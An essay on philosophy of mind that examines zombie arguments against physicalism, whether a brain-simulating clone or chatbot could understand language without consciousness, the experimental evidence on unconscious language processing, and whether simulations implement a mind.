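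According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies*, scientists in the nineteenth century began to think that every physical event has a physical cause. If they were right, physics could explain every movement of Mao's mouth without mentioning his experience. T. H. Huxley concluded that people are "conscious automata", whose experiences are by-products of their brains and have no effects, a view now called epiphenomenalism. In 1931 G. F. Stout pointed out that if this view were true, human bodies could have built bridges, made speeches in Parliament and argued about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. He thought common sense would find this incredible.

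In 1970 Keith Campbell described an "imitation man", whose brain states match ours physically and chemically but who feels no pain and sees no colours. Robert Kirk then used zombies against physicalism in general in two 1974 papers, "Sentience and Behaviour" and "Zombies versus Materialists". In his encyclopedia entry on zombies, Kirk admits that the early arguments relied on much the same intuitions as the idea itself. Chalmers made the most systematic case in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). By then Kirk was turning against the idea. The *Review of 'Zombies and Consciousness' by Robert Kirk* (2007) reports that he now argues, "contra his former self", that the zombie story contains a hidden contradiction.

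### The argument against physicalism

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives the argument in steps that amount to this:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness.
4. Therefore the physical facts do not fix the facts about consciousness, and physicalism is false.

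A more precise version of the argument starts from the claim that "P and not Q" is conceivable, where P is the complete physical truth about the universe and Q is any truth about experience, such as that Mao has a headache. Experience doesn't have to disappear altogether, because a physical duplicate of Mao with a slightly milder headache would be enough.

The argument depends on what "conceivable" means. Someone who understands circles and fractions but doesn't know that π is irrational can, in a loose sense, conceive of a circle whose circumference is exactly 22/7 times its diameter, though no such circle is possible. If this counted as conceiving, step 2 would be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore uses a stricter definition, under which something is conceivable only if reasoning alone could never rule it out. This makes step 2 easier to believe but step 1 harder.

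Chalmers supports step 1 with the example of tiny people who take over the work of someone's neurons. Even a person who expects the resulting system to be conscious can agree that the question is open, and that it isn't contradictory to say the system feels nothing. But then it is hard to see why it would be contradictory to say the same about a system with neurons in place of the tiny people.

Step 3 is the least controversial. Saul Kripke asked whether God, after creating the whole physical universe, would have had to do anything more to provide for consciousness. A physicalist has to say no. A dualist can agree that brains like Mao's always come with experience in our world, if she thinks a law of nature connects them, so the physicalist has to claim more than that. Such a law would make zombies naturally impossible, but they might still be logically possible. Chalmers thinks zombies are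 probably naturally impossible, but he needs to claim only that they could have existed under other laws.

Chalmers also needs the premise that our world contains conscious experiences. It comes first in the version of his argument that *Describing zombies* quotes from *The Conscious Mind*. If nobody in our world had ever felt anything, a physical duplicate without experience would lack nothing that our world has.

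### The same organisation in a different body

A zombie twin of Mao would be physically identical to him, with the same molecules in the same places. The clone shares Mao's organisation at the level of neurons, but it differs from him physically because its skull contains equipment for exchanging signals with a supercomputer.

Writers about machines often ignore this difference. Goldstein and Stanovsky call their chatbot, Z, the chatbot equivalent of a philosophical zombie, though it runs on ordinary computer hardware. Cutrona (2005), in *Zombies in Searle's Chinese Room*, describes a "Zhang zombie", which has a human body but contains a device that uses an enormous table to look up what a man called Zhang would do. In a footnote he concedes that a physical examination would reveal the device, so he may have made only a golem or an android. He adds that anything physically indistinguishable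 from a human being is, in his opinion, a human being. He can therefore consistently accept mindless imitations of people while rejecting zombies in the strict sense.

Many physicalists could take a similar position on the clone. Suppose a physicalist thinks that pain is a particular chemical process in living neurons. Any physical duplicate of Mao has this process whenever Mao does, so it can't be a zombie. But the supercomputer only calculates what the neurons would do, and nothing in it undergoes the process. This physicalist would conclude that zombies are impossible and that the clone feels no pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plenty of physicalists accept that a merely functional duplicate of a person might lack qualia.

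A zombie is physically identical to Mao, so it also shares his organisation. Functionalists define experience by its functional role, so they have to say that the zombie would have experience, and that the clone would too if its simulated neurons really affect one another. Functionalism therefore rules out zombies, though non-functionalists can also reject them.

### Four combinations of answers

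Chalmers believes that zombies are logically possible and that a silicon duplicate of Mao would be conscious. These beliefs are compatible because they answer different questions about how experience depends on the physical world. The first is whether the physical facts alone make experience unavoidable, or whether it also depends on a law that could have been different, like the law of gravity. The second is which physical features matter, whether the brain's chemistry, its organisation or something else. Chalmers answers that experience depends on a law of nature, and that this law ties it to organisation. Under the actual laws, then, the clone has the experiences Mao would have. In a world that lacked this law but was otherwise the same, neither Mao nor the clone would have any experiences.

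Chalmers's fading qualia argument can't show that a duplicate without experience is logically impossible, because it assumes that Mao is conscious, which Chalmers thinks we know from experience and could not deduce from physics. He can even use the tiny people in both arguments, saying in one that they could conceivably produce no experience and in the fading qualia argument that they would in fact produce it.

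| Could zombies exist under some laws of nature? | Would the clone be conscious under ours? | Who holds this | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Chalmers | Our laws tie experience to organisation |
| Yes | No | An imaginable dualist | Our laws tie experience to living neurons |
| No | Yes | Dennett | Having all of Mao's capacities is being conscious |
| No | Doubtful | Block | Experience may depend on what a brain is made of |

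Dennett's place in the table follows from his general view of the mind and his reply about the China brain. Block used the China brain to question whether organisation is enough for experience, and Chalmers counts Block among the physicalists who find zombies conceivable but not possible. Searle is harder to place. He predicts that a silicon copy of the brain's organisation would not be conscious, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his 1992 book in support of the view that zombies are conceivable. But he thinks brains cause consciousness through their physical powers, so he would expect a physical duplicate of Mao in our world to be conscious.

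### Whether anyone has really conceived of a zombie

Dennett denies step 1. He thinks people who claim to conceive of zombies "invariably underestimate the task of conception" and end up imagining something that doesn't fit their own definition. A zombie Mao at a basketball game has to pick out the red shirts, lose his train of thought when the crowd roars, and remember the last basket well enough to argue about it. In Dennett's view, consciousness is a huge collection of such capacities, so a zombie that had all of them would be conscious.

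Dennett compares the believer in zombies to someone who insists that life is something over and above growth, metabolism and reproduction. Chalmers replies that the vitalists, who thought physics could never explain life, mostly agreed that these functions were what needed explaining. They doubted only that a physical mechanism could perform them. He thinks experience is different because each of us knows from our own case that there is something to explain besides what our brains do. Chalmers admits that the debate usually comes down to intuition here. He says that most people share his, and that even among materialists Dennett's side is a small minority. That doesn't prove Dennett wrong, but it means he can't rely on the comparison with life. He has to show directly that nothing is left to explain once we have explained what our brains do.

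Dennett rejects the idea of zombies because they would have all of Mao's capacities. The clone has those capacities too, so if his argument succeeds, it also supports the view that the clone understands language.

Daniel Stoljar rejects step 1 for another reason. He argues that we probably don't know all the physical facts that matter, so when we think we are imagining all of them without experience, we are imagining only some. Chalmers answers that any future physics will describe how things are arranged and how they change, and that from such a description we can deduce only more facts about arrangement and change. Even if Stoljar is right, we still don't know what to expect from the clone, because the unknown facts might be true of neurons but not of computer chips.

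### Conceivable but impossible

Other physicalists accept step 1 but deny step 2, and they use water to explain why. Before modern chemistry, people could not have worked out by reasoning alone that water is H₂O, so in that sense it was conceivable that water was something else. But if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else, and lakes filled with a different substance, XYZ, would not contain water. These physicalists say that a conscious state such as pain is identical to a brain state in the same way, and that we can conceive of the brain state without the pain only because we have two concepts for one thing.

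Chalmers objects that someone who knew every physical fact could work out that water is H₂O, because she would know which substance fills the lakes and falls as rain. But these physicalists agree that she could not work out what pain feels like from those facts alone. So the connection between pain and the brain would be a basic fact that nothing else explains. Elsewhere we find such facts only among the fundamental laws of nature, which connect two different things, whereas an identity involves only one. Some physicalists, such as David Papineau, answer that identities don't need explaining. Chalmers thinks this misses the point, because we can at least deduce the other identities from more basic facts.

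In his more technical reply, he says that when we conceive that water isn't H₂O, we conceive of a world in which XYZ fills the lakes. That world is possible, and we go wrong only if we call its liquid "water". In standard cases of this kind, we conceive of something possible but misdescribe it. But it is hard to see how we could have misdescribed the zombie world. A liquid can look and taste like water without being water, whereas anything that feels like pain is pain. So if nothing in the world we conceive feels like pain, there is no pain in it.

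Chalmers leaves physicalists one way to deny that a full physical duplicate could be a zombie, a view called Russellian monism. Physics describes what particles do, but perhaps not what they are like in themselves. The zombie world we conceive might match ours in everything that particles do but differ in their inner nature, and consciousness might depend on that nature. Many physicalists would rather not accept this view, because it puts the source of consciousness into matter itself.

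Physicalists can also argue that consciousness is a special case because of how we think about it. Brian Loar says we recognise our own pain directly, whereas we think about neurons through a theory. Two such different concepts could refer to the same property even if we could never discover this by reasoning. In his view, it is up to Chalmers to show that different concepts must refer to different properties. Chalmers says Loar hasn't explained how two such concepts could refer to the same thing, and he regards this as one of the central open disputes about consciousness.

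Keith Frankish has a simpler objection to step 2. He describes an "anti-zombie", a duplicate of one of us that is conscious because of the physical facts alone. Anti-zombies seem conceivable too, so by step 2 they are possible. But if Mao's physical properties are enough to make his anti-zombie twin conscious, they also make his zombie twin conscious, so it isn't a zombie. Step 2 therefore can't be true if both beings are conceivable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most promising reply is to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. That weakens the appeal of step 1, because a defender of zombies can no longer rely on a description sounding coherent.

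Anyone who rejects zombies by comparing pain with water still has to say which state pain is. If it is a chemical state of neurons, the clone has only a state that functions like pain, just as XYZ on Twin Earth functions like water without being water. If it is a functional state, the clone's pain is as real as Mao's.

### What a zombie says about itself

Mao's zombie twin smells roasting coffee and says, "I love that smell!" He might be mistaken, lying, or using "smell" to mean something else. Nigel Thomas argues that every possible interpretation creates serious problems for defenders of zombies.

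Mao's zombie twin says the same words as Mao for purely physical reasons, without having any experience. If Mao's words have the same physical causes, his experience does not help cause them, or even his belief that he is conscious. This consequence of epiphenomenalism, which Stout found incredible, is the most serious problem for defenders of zombies. They can avoid it by claiming that in our world experience is nonphysical and does affect the brain. But that conflicts with the evidence that physical events have physical causes, and a world in which experience has no effects would still have to be conceivable.

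Many philosophers also hold that we can know about something, or refer to it, only if it affects us. If so, people in such a world couldn't know about their own experiences or even talk about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers replies that we are directly "acquainted" with our experiences. On his view, Mao's experience of the coffee justifies his belief about it simply by being there, while his twin forms the same belief without that justification.

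Kirk thinks acquaintance isn't enough. Mao can attend to the smell, remember yesterday's coffee and notice that today's is stronger. All of this requires one change to cause another, so experiences without effects can't take part in it. The brain processes responsible would carry on in the same way without the experiences, and Kirk can't see how those processes could put Mao in touch with the experiences. *Robert Kirk's Attempted Intellectual Filicide* (Sepetyi, 2021) explains how Kirk uses such worries to argue that zombies are inconceivable. Kirk argues that anyone who can conceive of a zombie world should also be able to conceive of changing it into a certain other world, and that the description of this second world is incoherent.

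Chalmers can insist that he never meant acquaintance to be a causal relation. He then has to accept that, if physical causes explain everything we do, he would have written *The Conscious Mind* even if he had never been conscious. That is a good reason to doubt that zombies are possible, although it isn't a contradiction.

It is not an equally good reason to think that the clone is conscious. Someone who doubts the clone can say that Mao's enjoyment of the coffee is a state of his neurons and that this state makes him speak. The clone says the same thing because a state of the supercomputer has the same effect on its mouth. Its words then have a different physical cause from Mao's, so even if the clone feels nothing, Mao's experience can still explain what he says. (Whether the clone's saying so is evidence that it enjoys the coffee is another matter.)

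### Calling the clone a zombie

Calling the clone a zombie in the loose sense means that it behaves as Mao would but feels nothing. This states the doubt about the clone without giving a reason for it, and the conceivability argument doesn't supply one. If that argument succeeds, the physical facts alone guarantee neither that the clone is conscious nor that Mao is. Nobody infers from this that Mao feels nothing, or that an actual exact physical copy of him would feel nothing. To support the doubt, one has to find something that Mao's brain has and the supercomputer lacks, such as a particular chemistry or physical layout, and show that experience depends on it under the actual laws of nature.

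## Whether understanding requires consciousness

Suppose the doubt is justified and the clone feels nothing. When it hears that the kettle is boiling, it still turns off the gas, but it has no experience of the sentence. If understanding consists in what the clone can do, or in what its states are about, the clone could still understand what it hears. Searle and several later philosophers think it cannot, because without at least the possibility of experience its states would not be about anything.

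### Meaning and consciousness of meaning

In "Fast Thinking", a chapter of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett accuses Searle of confusing meaning with consciousness of meaning. The man in the Chinese room says the symbols mean nothing to him. We have no reason to doubt him, but he can report only what he is conscious of. According to Dennett, the man's report shows at most that a program can't produce consciousness of meaning. The man can't tell by introspection whether the program's states have meaning.

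This is a fair criticism of Searle's argument, but Dennett isn't defending unconscious understanding. He thinks anything with all of Mao's capacities is conscious, so he would reject the supposition that the clone feels nothing.

In Søgaard's view, understanding is a public ability and not a private experience. He says Searle makes what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake, treating one kind of thing as if it were another. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) quotes Søgaard as relying on the "empirical observation that language understanding can be unconscious". Søgaard mentions drivers who are lost in thought and reach the office with no memory of the traffic lights they stopped at, and people who talk at length in their sleep, including one who described a tree full of peacocks and told somebody called Larry to fetch the camera.

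But these people probably do have experiences. The driver may have seen the lights and forgotten them, and the sleeper was presumably dreaming about peacocks. They lack awareness only in that they don't notice or remember what they are doing. So the examples suggest that someone can understand without being aware of understanding, which Searle can accept. They don't show whether a being with no experience at all could understand anything.

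### Searle's connection principle

Searle agrees that most of what people believe is unconscious at any given moment. Mao still believes that the kettle is in the kitchen when he is in a dreamless sleep. But in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle argues that a state counts as mental only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. He calls this the connection principle, and his argument for it runs roughly as follows:

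1. A thought presents its object in a particular way. A child who has never heard of hydrogen can want water without wanting H₂O. Searle calls this feature of a thought its aspectual shape.
2. Facts about behaviour and neurons, described from the outside, never fully determine a thought's aspectual shape.
3. While a belief is unconscious, there is nothing to it except the state of some neurons.
4. So the unconscious belief can have an aspectual shape only because those neurons are able to produce a conscious thought with that shape.

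Mao's belief about the kettle passes this test because he can wake up and think about the kettle. A belief that he can't bring to mind because of a brain injury also passes, since Searle requires only that it could become conscious in principle. The process that insulates nerve fibres with myelin fails, which is uncontroversial. Many linguists think speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't become conscious of. Searle applies the same principle to these rules and concludes that they are not mental states at all, which many linguists would find hard to accept.

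If the clone can't have experiences, all of its states fail the test, so it would have no beliefs about kettles, and its words would mean something only to the people listening.

The weakest part of the argument is step 2. The child who wants water drinks from the tap and ignores a bottle labelled "H₂O", while a chemist would accept either. This looks like a difference in aspectual shape that we can discover by observing behaviour. Searle answers that such behaviour is only evidence of how the child thinks about water and doesn't *make* it the case that she thinks about it that way. Functionalists will disagree, so the connection principle can't persuade them. But it does explain how Searle can connect meaning with consciousness without claiming that we are conscious of everything we believe.

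### Experience as the source of meaning

Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) connect the two more directly in *The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality*, arguing that experience alone is enough to give a person's thoughts one kind of content, called narrow content. Their example is a brain in a vat whose experiences are exactly like Mao's because a computer stimulates its nerves in the right way. If it seems to the brain that there is a kettle on the stove and there isn't one, the brain is mistaken, so its experience already represents the world as being a certain way. Horgan and Tienson accept that reference to particular people and substances also depends on the thinker's surroundings. The brain therefore couldn't think about Mao's teacher Lin, but it would share narrow content with Mao.

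Philosophers who defend phenomenal intentionality regard the content that comes from experience as the basic kind. On this view, the brain in the vat has more in common with Mao than an unconscious clone does, even if the clone lives in his house and makes his tea. The clone might satisfy an externalist, since its states are connected in the right way to real kettles, but it would have no content from experience.

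They still have to explain Mao's unconscious beliefs. Uriah Kriegel, in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), suggests that an unconscious state has a given content if an ideal interpreter would assign it that content. The interpreter's own thoughts get their content from experience. His view seems more favorable to the clone than Searle's principle, because anyone who can interpret Mao's unconscious beliefs should be able to interpret the clone's states in the same way. The clone could then have beliefs about kettles in the sense that Mao has them while asleep, but it would never have the content that comes from experience, on which Kriegel thinks all other content depends.

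One difficulty for these views is that experience doesn't seem fine-grained enough to determine everything we think. A person who can't tell elms from beeches may have the same mental image when she thinks about either tree. An externalist can say that her thoughts differ because the two words have different histories. It is unclear what kind of experience could fix the content of a more abstract thought, such as that inflation will fall next year. Horgan and Tienson's view requires an experience of thinking and understanding that goes beyond images and sounds.

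### Two people listening to the news

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagines Jacques, who speaks only French, and Jack, who speaks only English, listening to the news in French. The same sounds reach both men, but only Jacques understands the news. Strawson thinks it is obvious that their experiences are very different, and he attributes the difference to what he calls understanding-experience.

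Few people would deny that the two experiences differ, but the difference can be explained in other ways. Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous stream of sound. A report about a flood may also make Jacques picture a river and worry about his sister. A critic might say that without the word boundaries, images and emotions, the two experiences would not differ.

Horgan and Tienson try to keep the sounds the same by using a single listener. The sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring" can mean that going to see one's relatives can be boring, or that relatives who come to stay can be. A listener who hears it first one way and then the other seems to notice a change, although the sounds and word boundaries stay the same. The critic can still answer that the listener imagines a long train journey in one case and an aunt on the sofa in the other. This disagreement seems difficult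 to resolve, because the two sides rely on introspection and report different things.

Even if Strawson is right, the unconscious clone might understand French, because an experience that usually accompanies understanding need not be necessary for it. The two can certainly come apart in the other direction. Wittgenstein discusses a pupil who looks at a series of numbers and suddenly feels that he can continue it. If he then writes down the wrong numbers, the feeling didn't amount to understanding. But if he continued the series correctly, explained the rule and corrected other people's mistakes, we wouldn't normally withdraw our judgement because he had felt nothing in particular. (He would still have had experiences of other kinds, so this doesn't show that a being without any could understand the rule.)

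### The chatbot Z

Goldstein and Stanovsky use their chatbot Z to find out how far people who disagree about machine understanding mean different things by "understanding". Z passes every language test, and we can inspect its code, its training data and everything else about how it works. It performs only mathematical operations on its input and seems to have no experience. They ask the reader whether Z understands.

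Readers who say yes have functional understanding in mind, which depends only on performance. Goldstein and Stanovsky find a similar idea in the philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language, we could say it knows what words mean with as much right as we say so of a human speaker. They think AI researchers implicitly use the same definition when they treat a task as a test of understanding. Researchers moved on to Go when programs began to beat people at chess, and to other tasks after programs won at Go too.

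Goldstein and Stanovsky argue that readers who deny that Z understands language must be requiring consciousness, because nothing else distinguishes Z from a person. They cite an early example, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Alan Turing quoted in 1950. Jefferson would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Goldstein and Stanovsky don't say whether the correct definition of understanding includes consciousness. They think the two sides disagree partly about what the word means, and that each definition leads to a different research programme.

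Their definition of conscious understanding is flawed because it doesn't require any connection between the performance and the experience. The man who has memorised the rules of the Chinese room functionally understands the task of answering Chinese questions, and he is conscious, so by this definition he consciously understands it. But Searle invented him as an example of somebody who understands no Chinese. To express what Searle had in mind, the definition would have to require that the man experience the *meaning* of the questions.

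Their diagnosis covers only part of the dispute about the unconscious clone, because some disagreement remains even if we stop using the word "understand". Everyone can accept that the clone responds as well as Mao does, since the case stipulates it, and that it doesn't experience the meaning of a sentence, since we are supposing that it has no experience at all. But suppose the kettle is cold and the clone says it is boiling. Someone who thinks that content depends on functional role will say that the clone has a false belief. Horgan and Tienson would have to say that it has no belief of the basic kind, and Searle that it has no belief at all.

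Goldstein and Stanovsky also consider the objection that Z is inconceivable because consciousness contributes to understanding language, so a machine couldn't pass every test without becoming conscious. They reply that this is compatible with requiring consciousness for understanding, since even functional understanding would then need it. Psychologists can investigate whether consciousness plays this role in people.

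### Words that nobody notices

In a common experiment called masked priming, a word appears on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and a pattern shown right before or after it keeps people from noticing it. They then see a string of letters and decide as quickly as possible whether it is a word. They may recognise "nurse" slightly faster if the hidden word was "doctor" than if it was "table".

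Eva Van den Bussche, Wim Van den Noortgate and Bert Reynvoet combined the results of many such experiments in *Mechanisms of masked priming* (2009). In some, people judged whether letters formed a word, and in others they read a word aloud. Hidden words with a related meaning helped them respond. The effect was stronger when people could associate a hidden word directly with a particular response, without processing its meaning. But the researchers found an effect even where such associations couldn't fully explain it, and concluded that people can process the meaning of a word they haven't consciously seen.

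Priming by a hidden word is far from an unconscious conversation. In priming experiments, a fully conscious person performs the task, and the hidden word only makes the response a little faster. This could happen simply because words such as "doctor" and "nurse" are strongly associated in memory. A person who registered only that the words had to do with dogs and biting could not tell "The dog bit the man" from "The man bit the dog". To take part in a conversation, a person has to combine words into sentences, remember what the other person said and work out what they want to know.

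In response to a similar objection, Søgaard points out that we wouldn't deny that someone understands language just because severe attention problems prevent them from holding a long conversation. But such a person can still grasp whole sentences, and single-word priming doesn't show that anyone does this unconsciously.

### Sentences that nobody notices

To study whole sentences, researchers need to hide them for longer than a brief mask allows. In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) used continuous flash suppression, in which a phrase appears in front of one eye while rapidly changing patterns flash in front of the other. At first people see only the patterns, and after some time they become aware of the phrase. According to Scientific American's *The Unconscious Brain Can Do Math*, more than 300 students took part.

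Phrases with unusual meanings, such as "I ironed coffee", reached awareness faster than ordinary ones, and so did phrases with unpleasant meanings. Neither "ironed" nor "coffee" is odd by itself, so people seemed to have combined the words before they were aware of them. In another experiment, the hidden stimulus was an arithmetic problem such as "9 − 3 − 4 =". People then responded faster to a visible 2 than to a wrong answer. This effect appeared for subtraction but, rather surprisingly, not for addition.

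The results were also surprising given an earlier experiment on single words, described in *Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression*, a review of such methods. The brain's electrical response to "apple" is normally smaller after a related word such as "orange" than after an unrelated one such as "doctor". This difference disappeared when the same technique hid "apple". If people can't process the meaning of one hidden word, it is hard to see how they could process the meaning of a phrase.

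Heyman and Moors (2014), in *Frequent Words Do Not Break Continuous Flash Suppression Differently from Infrequent*, found that real words broke through suppression no faster than invented ones, and common words no faster than rare ones. Their set-up did reproduce a well-known difference between upright and inverted faces, so it was sensitive enough to detect some differences.

Rabagliati, Robertson and Carmel (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, then tried to replicate and extend the findings about sentences in ten studies with high statistical power. They found no evidence that people could understand a phrase, or even a single word, without being aware of it. People did unconsciously register simpler features, such as a sentence's length and whether its alphabet was familiar. Pooling the data with earlier studies gave the same result.

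They also offered an explanation for the earlier success. Most phrases break through fairly quickly, but a few take a very long time. Their simulations showed that common rules for excluding data produce too many false positives when the data have this shape.

It is also hard to confirm that people were unaware. *Regressive research* points out that only three of the nine experiments by Sklar and colleagues included an objective test of awareness, and criticises selecting "unaware" participants after the experiment by their scores on such a test. Suppose someone sees enough of the hidden phrases to answer 60% of yes-or-no questions about them correctly. On a twenty-question test, she will get ten or fewer right about a quarter of the time. The researchers would then count her as unaware, and her partial awareness could produce an effect that looked unconscious.

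The evidence that people understand hidden sentences is therefore poor. Rabagliati and colleagues suggest that understanding language may well require consciousness. However, suppression may also weaken the signal from the eye that is shown the phrase, so the phrase could fail to reach the parts of the brain that process meaning, whether or not those parts need consciousness. Speech played to an unconscious person avoids this problem.

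### Stories under anaesthesia

HealthDay's *New Study Suggests The Brain Can Continue Learning* (2026) describes a study published on 6 May 2026 by a team at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The team inserted fine probes into the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in seven patients under general anaesthesia during epilepsy surgery, and recorded the activity of hundreds of individual neurons.

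Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* describes two experiments. In one, unconscious patients heard repeated tones with an occasional different one. Their neurons distinguished the unusual tones and became better at it over time. In the other, the patients heard short stories. Their neurons fired in different patterns for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and the researchers could use the patterns to predict upcoming words. The college says the findings suggest that understanding language doesn't require consciousness.

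This is stronger evidence than priming, because the neurons responded to continuous speech and no conscious person was doing a task. But a researcher who can tell from a patient's neurons whether a word was a noun has shown only that the neurons carry that information, not that the patient knew what happened in the story. None of the patients could answer a question about it. A brain might also anticipate the next word from habit, as many people can finish a proverb in a language they barely speak. The college warns that the findings come from one brain region and one type of anaesthesia, and may not apply to sleep or coma.

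Other results suggest that some anaesthetics disrupt the kind of processing that speech requires. Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2025) write in *Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* that the anaesthetic propofol suppresses the brain's response to long-term novelty even at doses too low to put people to sleep. Long-term novelty is a departure from a pattern that extends over many sounds. Following a spoken story also requires keeping track of a long series of sounds, although the two tasks are otherwise very different.

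We also can't be certain that the patients had no experiences. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* warns that an anaesthetised patient may be conscious but unable to respond, or unable to remember it later. Some people dream under anaesthesia. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* calls this disconnected consciousness and found only seven studies that had looked for signs of it in the brain.

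### Why human experiments can't decide about the clone

Suppose future experiments find that nobody understands a sentence without being conscious. When people lose consciousness, their brains also work differently. For example, distant regions coordinate less. So the experiments might show only that people need this coordination to understand. The clone has it, because its simulated neurons fire in the pattern of Mao's brain when he is awake. The clone also processes language as Mao does when he listens to someone, unlike a volunteer who hasn't noticed a word or a patient under anaesthesia.

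But such experiments could make us doubt that the clone is unconscious. If Mao needs consciousness to answer questions, and the clone answers them by the same steps, then perhaps the clone is conscious too. Someone who thinks that experience depends on living neurons will reply that simulated brain activity has the same function in the clone as conscious brain activity has in Mao.

Suppose an anaesthetised patient who has no experience at all answers a doctor's questions about a story. This would be a much better example for Søgaard than the absent-minded driver. But Searle could still say that the patient's states are mental because they are the kind that could become conscious, and Kriegel could say that they have derived content. Neither would have to change his mind about the clone, whose states, we are assuming, can never become conscious.

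## What an exact simulation copies and what it leaves out

So far we have assumed, in the functionalist's favor, that the clone's simulated neurons really affect one another. Supporters of brain simulation often build this into their definitions. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Anders Sandberg's description of a whole brain emulation as software that, when run on suitable hardware, has "an internal causal structure that is essentially the same" as the original brain's. But a machine might calculate what every neuron in Mao's brain will do next without having such a structure, just as an almanac correctly lists next year's positions of the planets without containing anything that orbits.

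### Three neurons and three numbers

Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, excite one another. Each fires at the next moment if at least one of the other two is firing now. If only A fires at first, B and C fire next, and all three fire at every moment after that.

An engineer can build this network from three chips with six wires between them. Each chip reads the voltages on its two incoming wires and sets the voltages on its two outgoing ones, and all three do this at the same time. If she cuts the wire from chip B to chip A, B no longer affects A directly, but the other connections keep working.

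She can also store three numbers in a computer's memory, with 1 for a neuron that is firing and 0 for one that isn't, and have a single processor update them in turn. The processor reads the numbers for B and C, calculates the new number for A, and stores it separately. It has to keep A's old number until it has calculated the new ones for B and C, because if it overwrote A immediately, B and C would have no active neighbour and the whole network would stop firing. After three calculations, the processor copies the new numbers over the old ones and starts again. The numbers go through the same sequence as the voltages on the chips.

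But no wire runs from B's place in memory to A's. B's number affects A's only because the processor fetches it, and the same circuits compute the numbers for all three neurons. This raises the question of whether B still excites A.

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, gives a test that implies it does. On his account, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. To apply this to the network, we match each neuron with its own region of the machine and decide which physical states of that region count as firing. Three neurons have eight possible combinations of firing and silence, so the machine has to satisfy eight conditions, one for each combination, including those that never come up. For example, being in the state for "only A fires" would have to reliably cause the machine to enter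 the state for "only B and C fire". The chips satisfy all eight conditions, and so does the memory, provided we read it only at the end of each round.

The test requires only that B's state make the right difference to A's next state, whether or not a wire connects them. A sceptic can agree that the computer passes and still feel that something is missing when one processor handles the interaction between every pair of neurons, but she then has to say what is missing.

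The test is harder to apply to a real supercomputer. Computers with virtual memory store a number wherever there is free space and find it again with a pointer, so a neuron may have no region of its own. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) admits that his requirement of separate regions may be too strict. He suggests that such a machine strictly implements a more complicated computation, pointers included, which bears a purely mathematical relation to the simpler one. That is awkward for the defender of the clone, because the sceptic thinks the supercomputer has just this kind of relation to Mao's neurons.

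### Whether a wall runs every program

Other philosophers think that running a program can't be what matters, because even ordinary objects run programs under some interpretation. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, claimed that under the right interpretation his wall was running the word processor WordStar. Putnam had offered a detailed proof of a similar claim two years earlier. If they are right, a functionalist who says that the clone understands because of the program it runs would have to say that walls understand too.

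Putnam's proof concerns any ordinary object, such as a rock, between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same state twice. Putnam takes a program that alternates between two states, X and Y. He lets X stand for the states the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and Y for its states during the other three. The rock has then gone through XYXYXYX, as the program requires. We could do the same with the three neurons by letting the rock's first minute stand for "only A fires", its second for "only B and C fire", and the rest for "all three fire".

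Chalmers objects that this mapping matches the rock to only a single run of the network. If no neuron had been firing at the start, the network would have stayed inactive, but nothing about the rock corresponds to this. Even the actual run was unreliable, since the rock would have gone through other states if the sun had come out. A videotape of someone's life also goes through the right sequence of states, but he doesn't think the tape has a mind.

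He repairs Putnam's argument before answering it. Suppose the object contains a clock, which reliably moves through a series of states, and a dial, which stays where someone sets it. The first dial setting can stand for the program's actual run, the second for a run that starts from some unused state, and so on until every state is covered. The object then satisfies all the conditions for running any program that takes no input and whose states have no parts. Most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial. For programs that take input, the object must also behave correctly and keep a record of its inputs. In that case, two people who behaved alike would run the same programs, and so have the same minds, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record the inputs.

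Chalmers concludes that such programs are too simple to describe a mind, because they lack separate rules for separate parts. A system with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible states, has to satisfy at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conditions, and no wall will do so by accident. An object could still satisfy these conditions if each of its parts recorded the previous state of every part. But an object that imitated our three neurons in this way would triple in size at every step, growing about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after a hundred steps. He thinks that such an object shouldn't count as running the program, and admits that his definition needs another clause to exclude it.

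This is a convincing answer to the wall objection. Whether the clone's supercomputer has Mao's organisation is then a matter of fact, and doesn't depend on how an observer interprets it.

### Hurricanes and furnaces

Even if the supercomputer has Mao's organisation, it may lack his mind. A simulated hurricane doesn't blow down any trees, however closely its parts match the storm's. Chalmers agrees, because a hurricane has to contain wind. He calls a property an organisational invariant if every system with the same causal organisation shares it. Flying, digestion and being a tube of toothpaste are not organisational invariants. We could replace the toothpaste with peanut butter, for example, without changing how the parts affect one another. A simulation has a property of the original, rather than merely representing it, only if that property is an organisational invariant.

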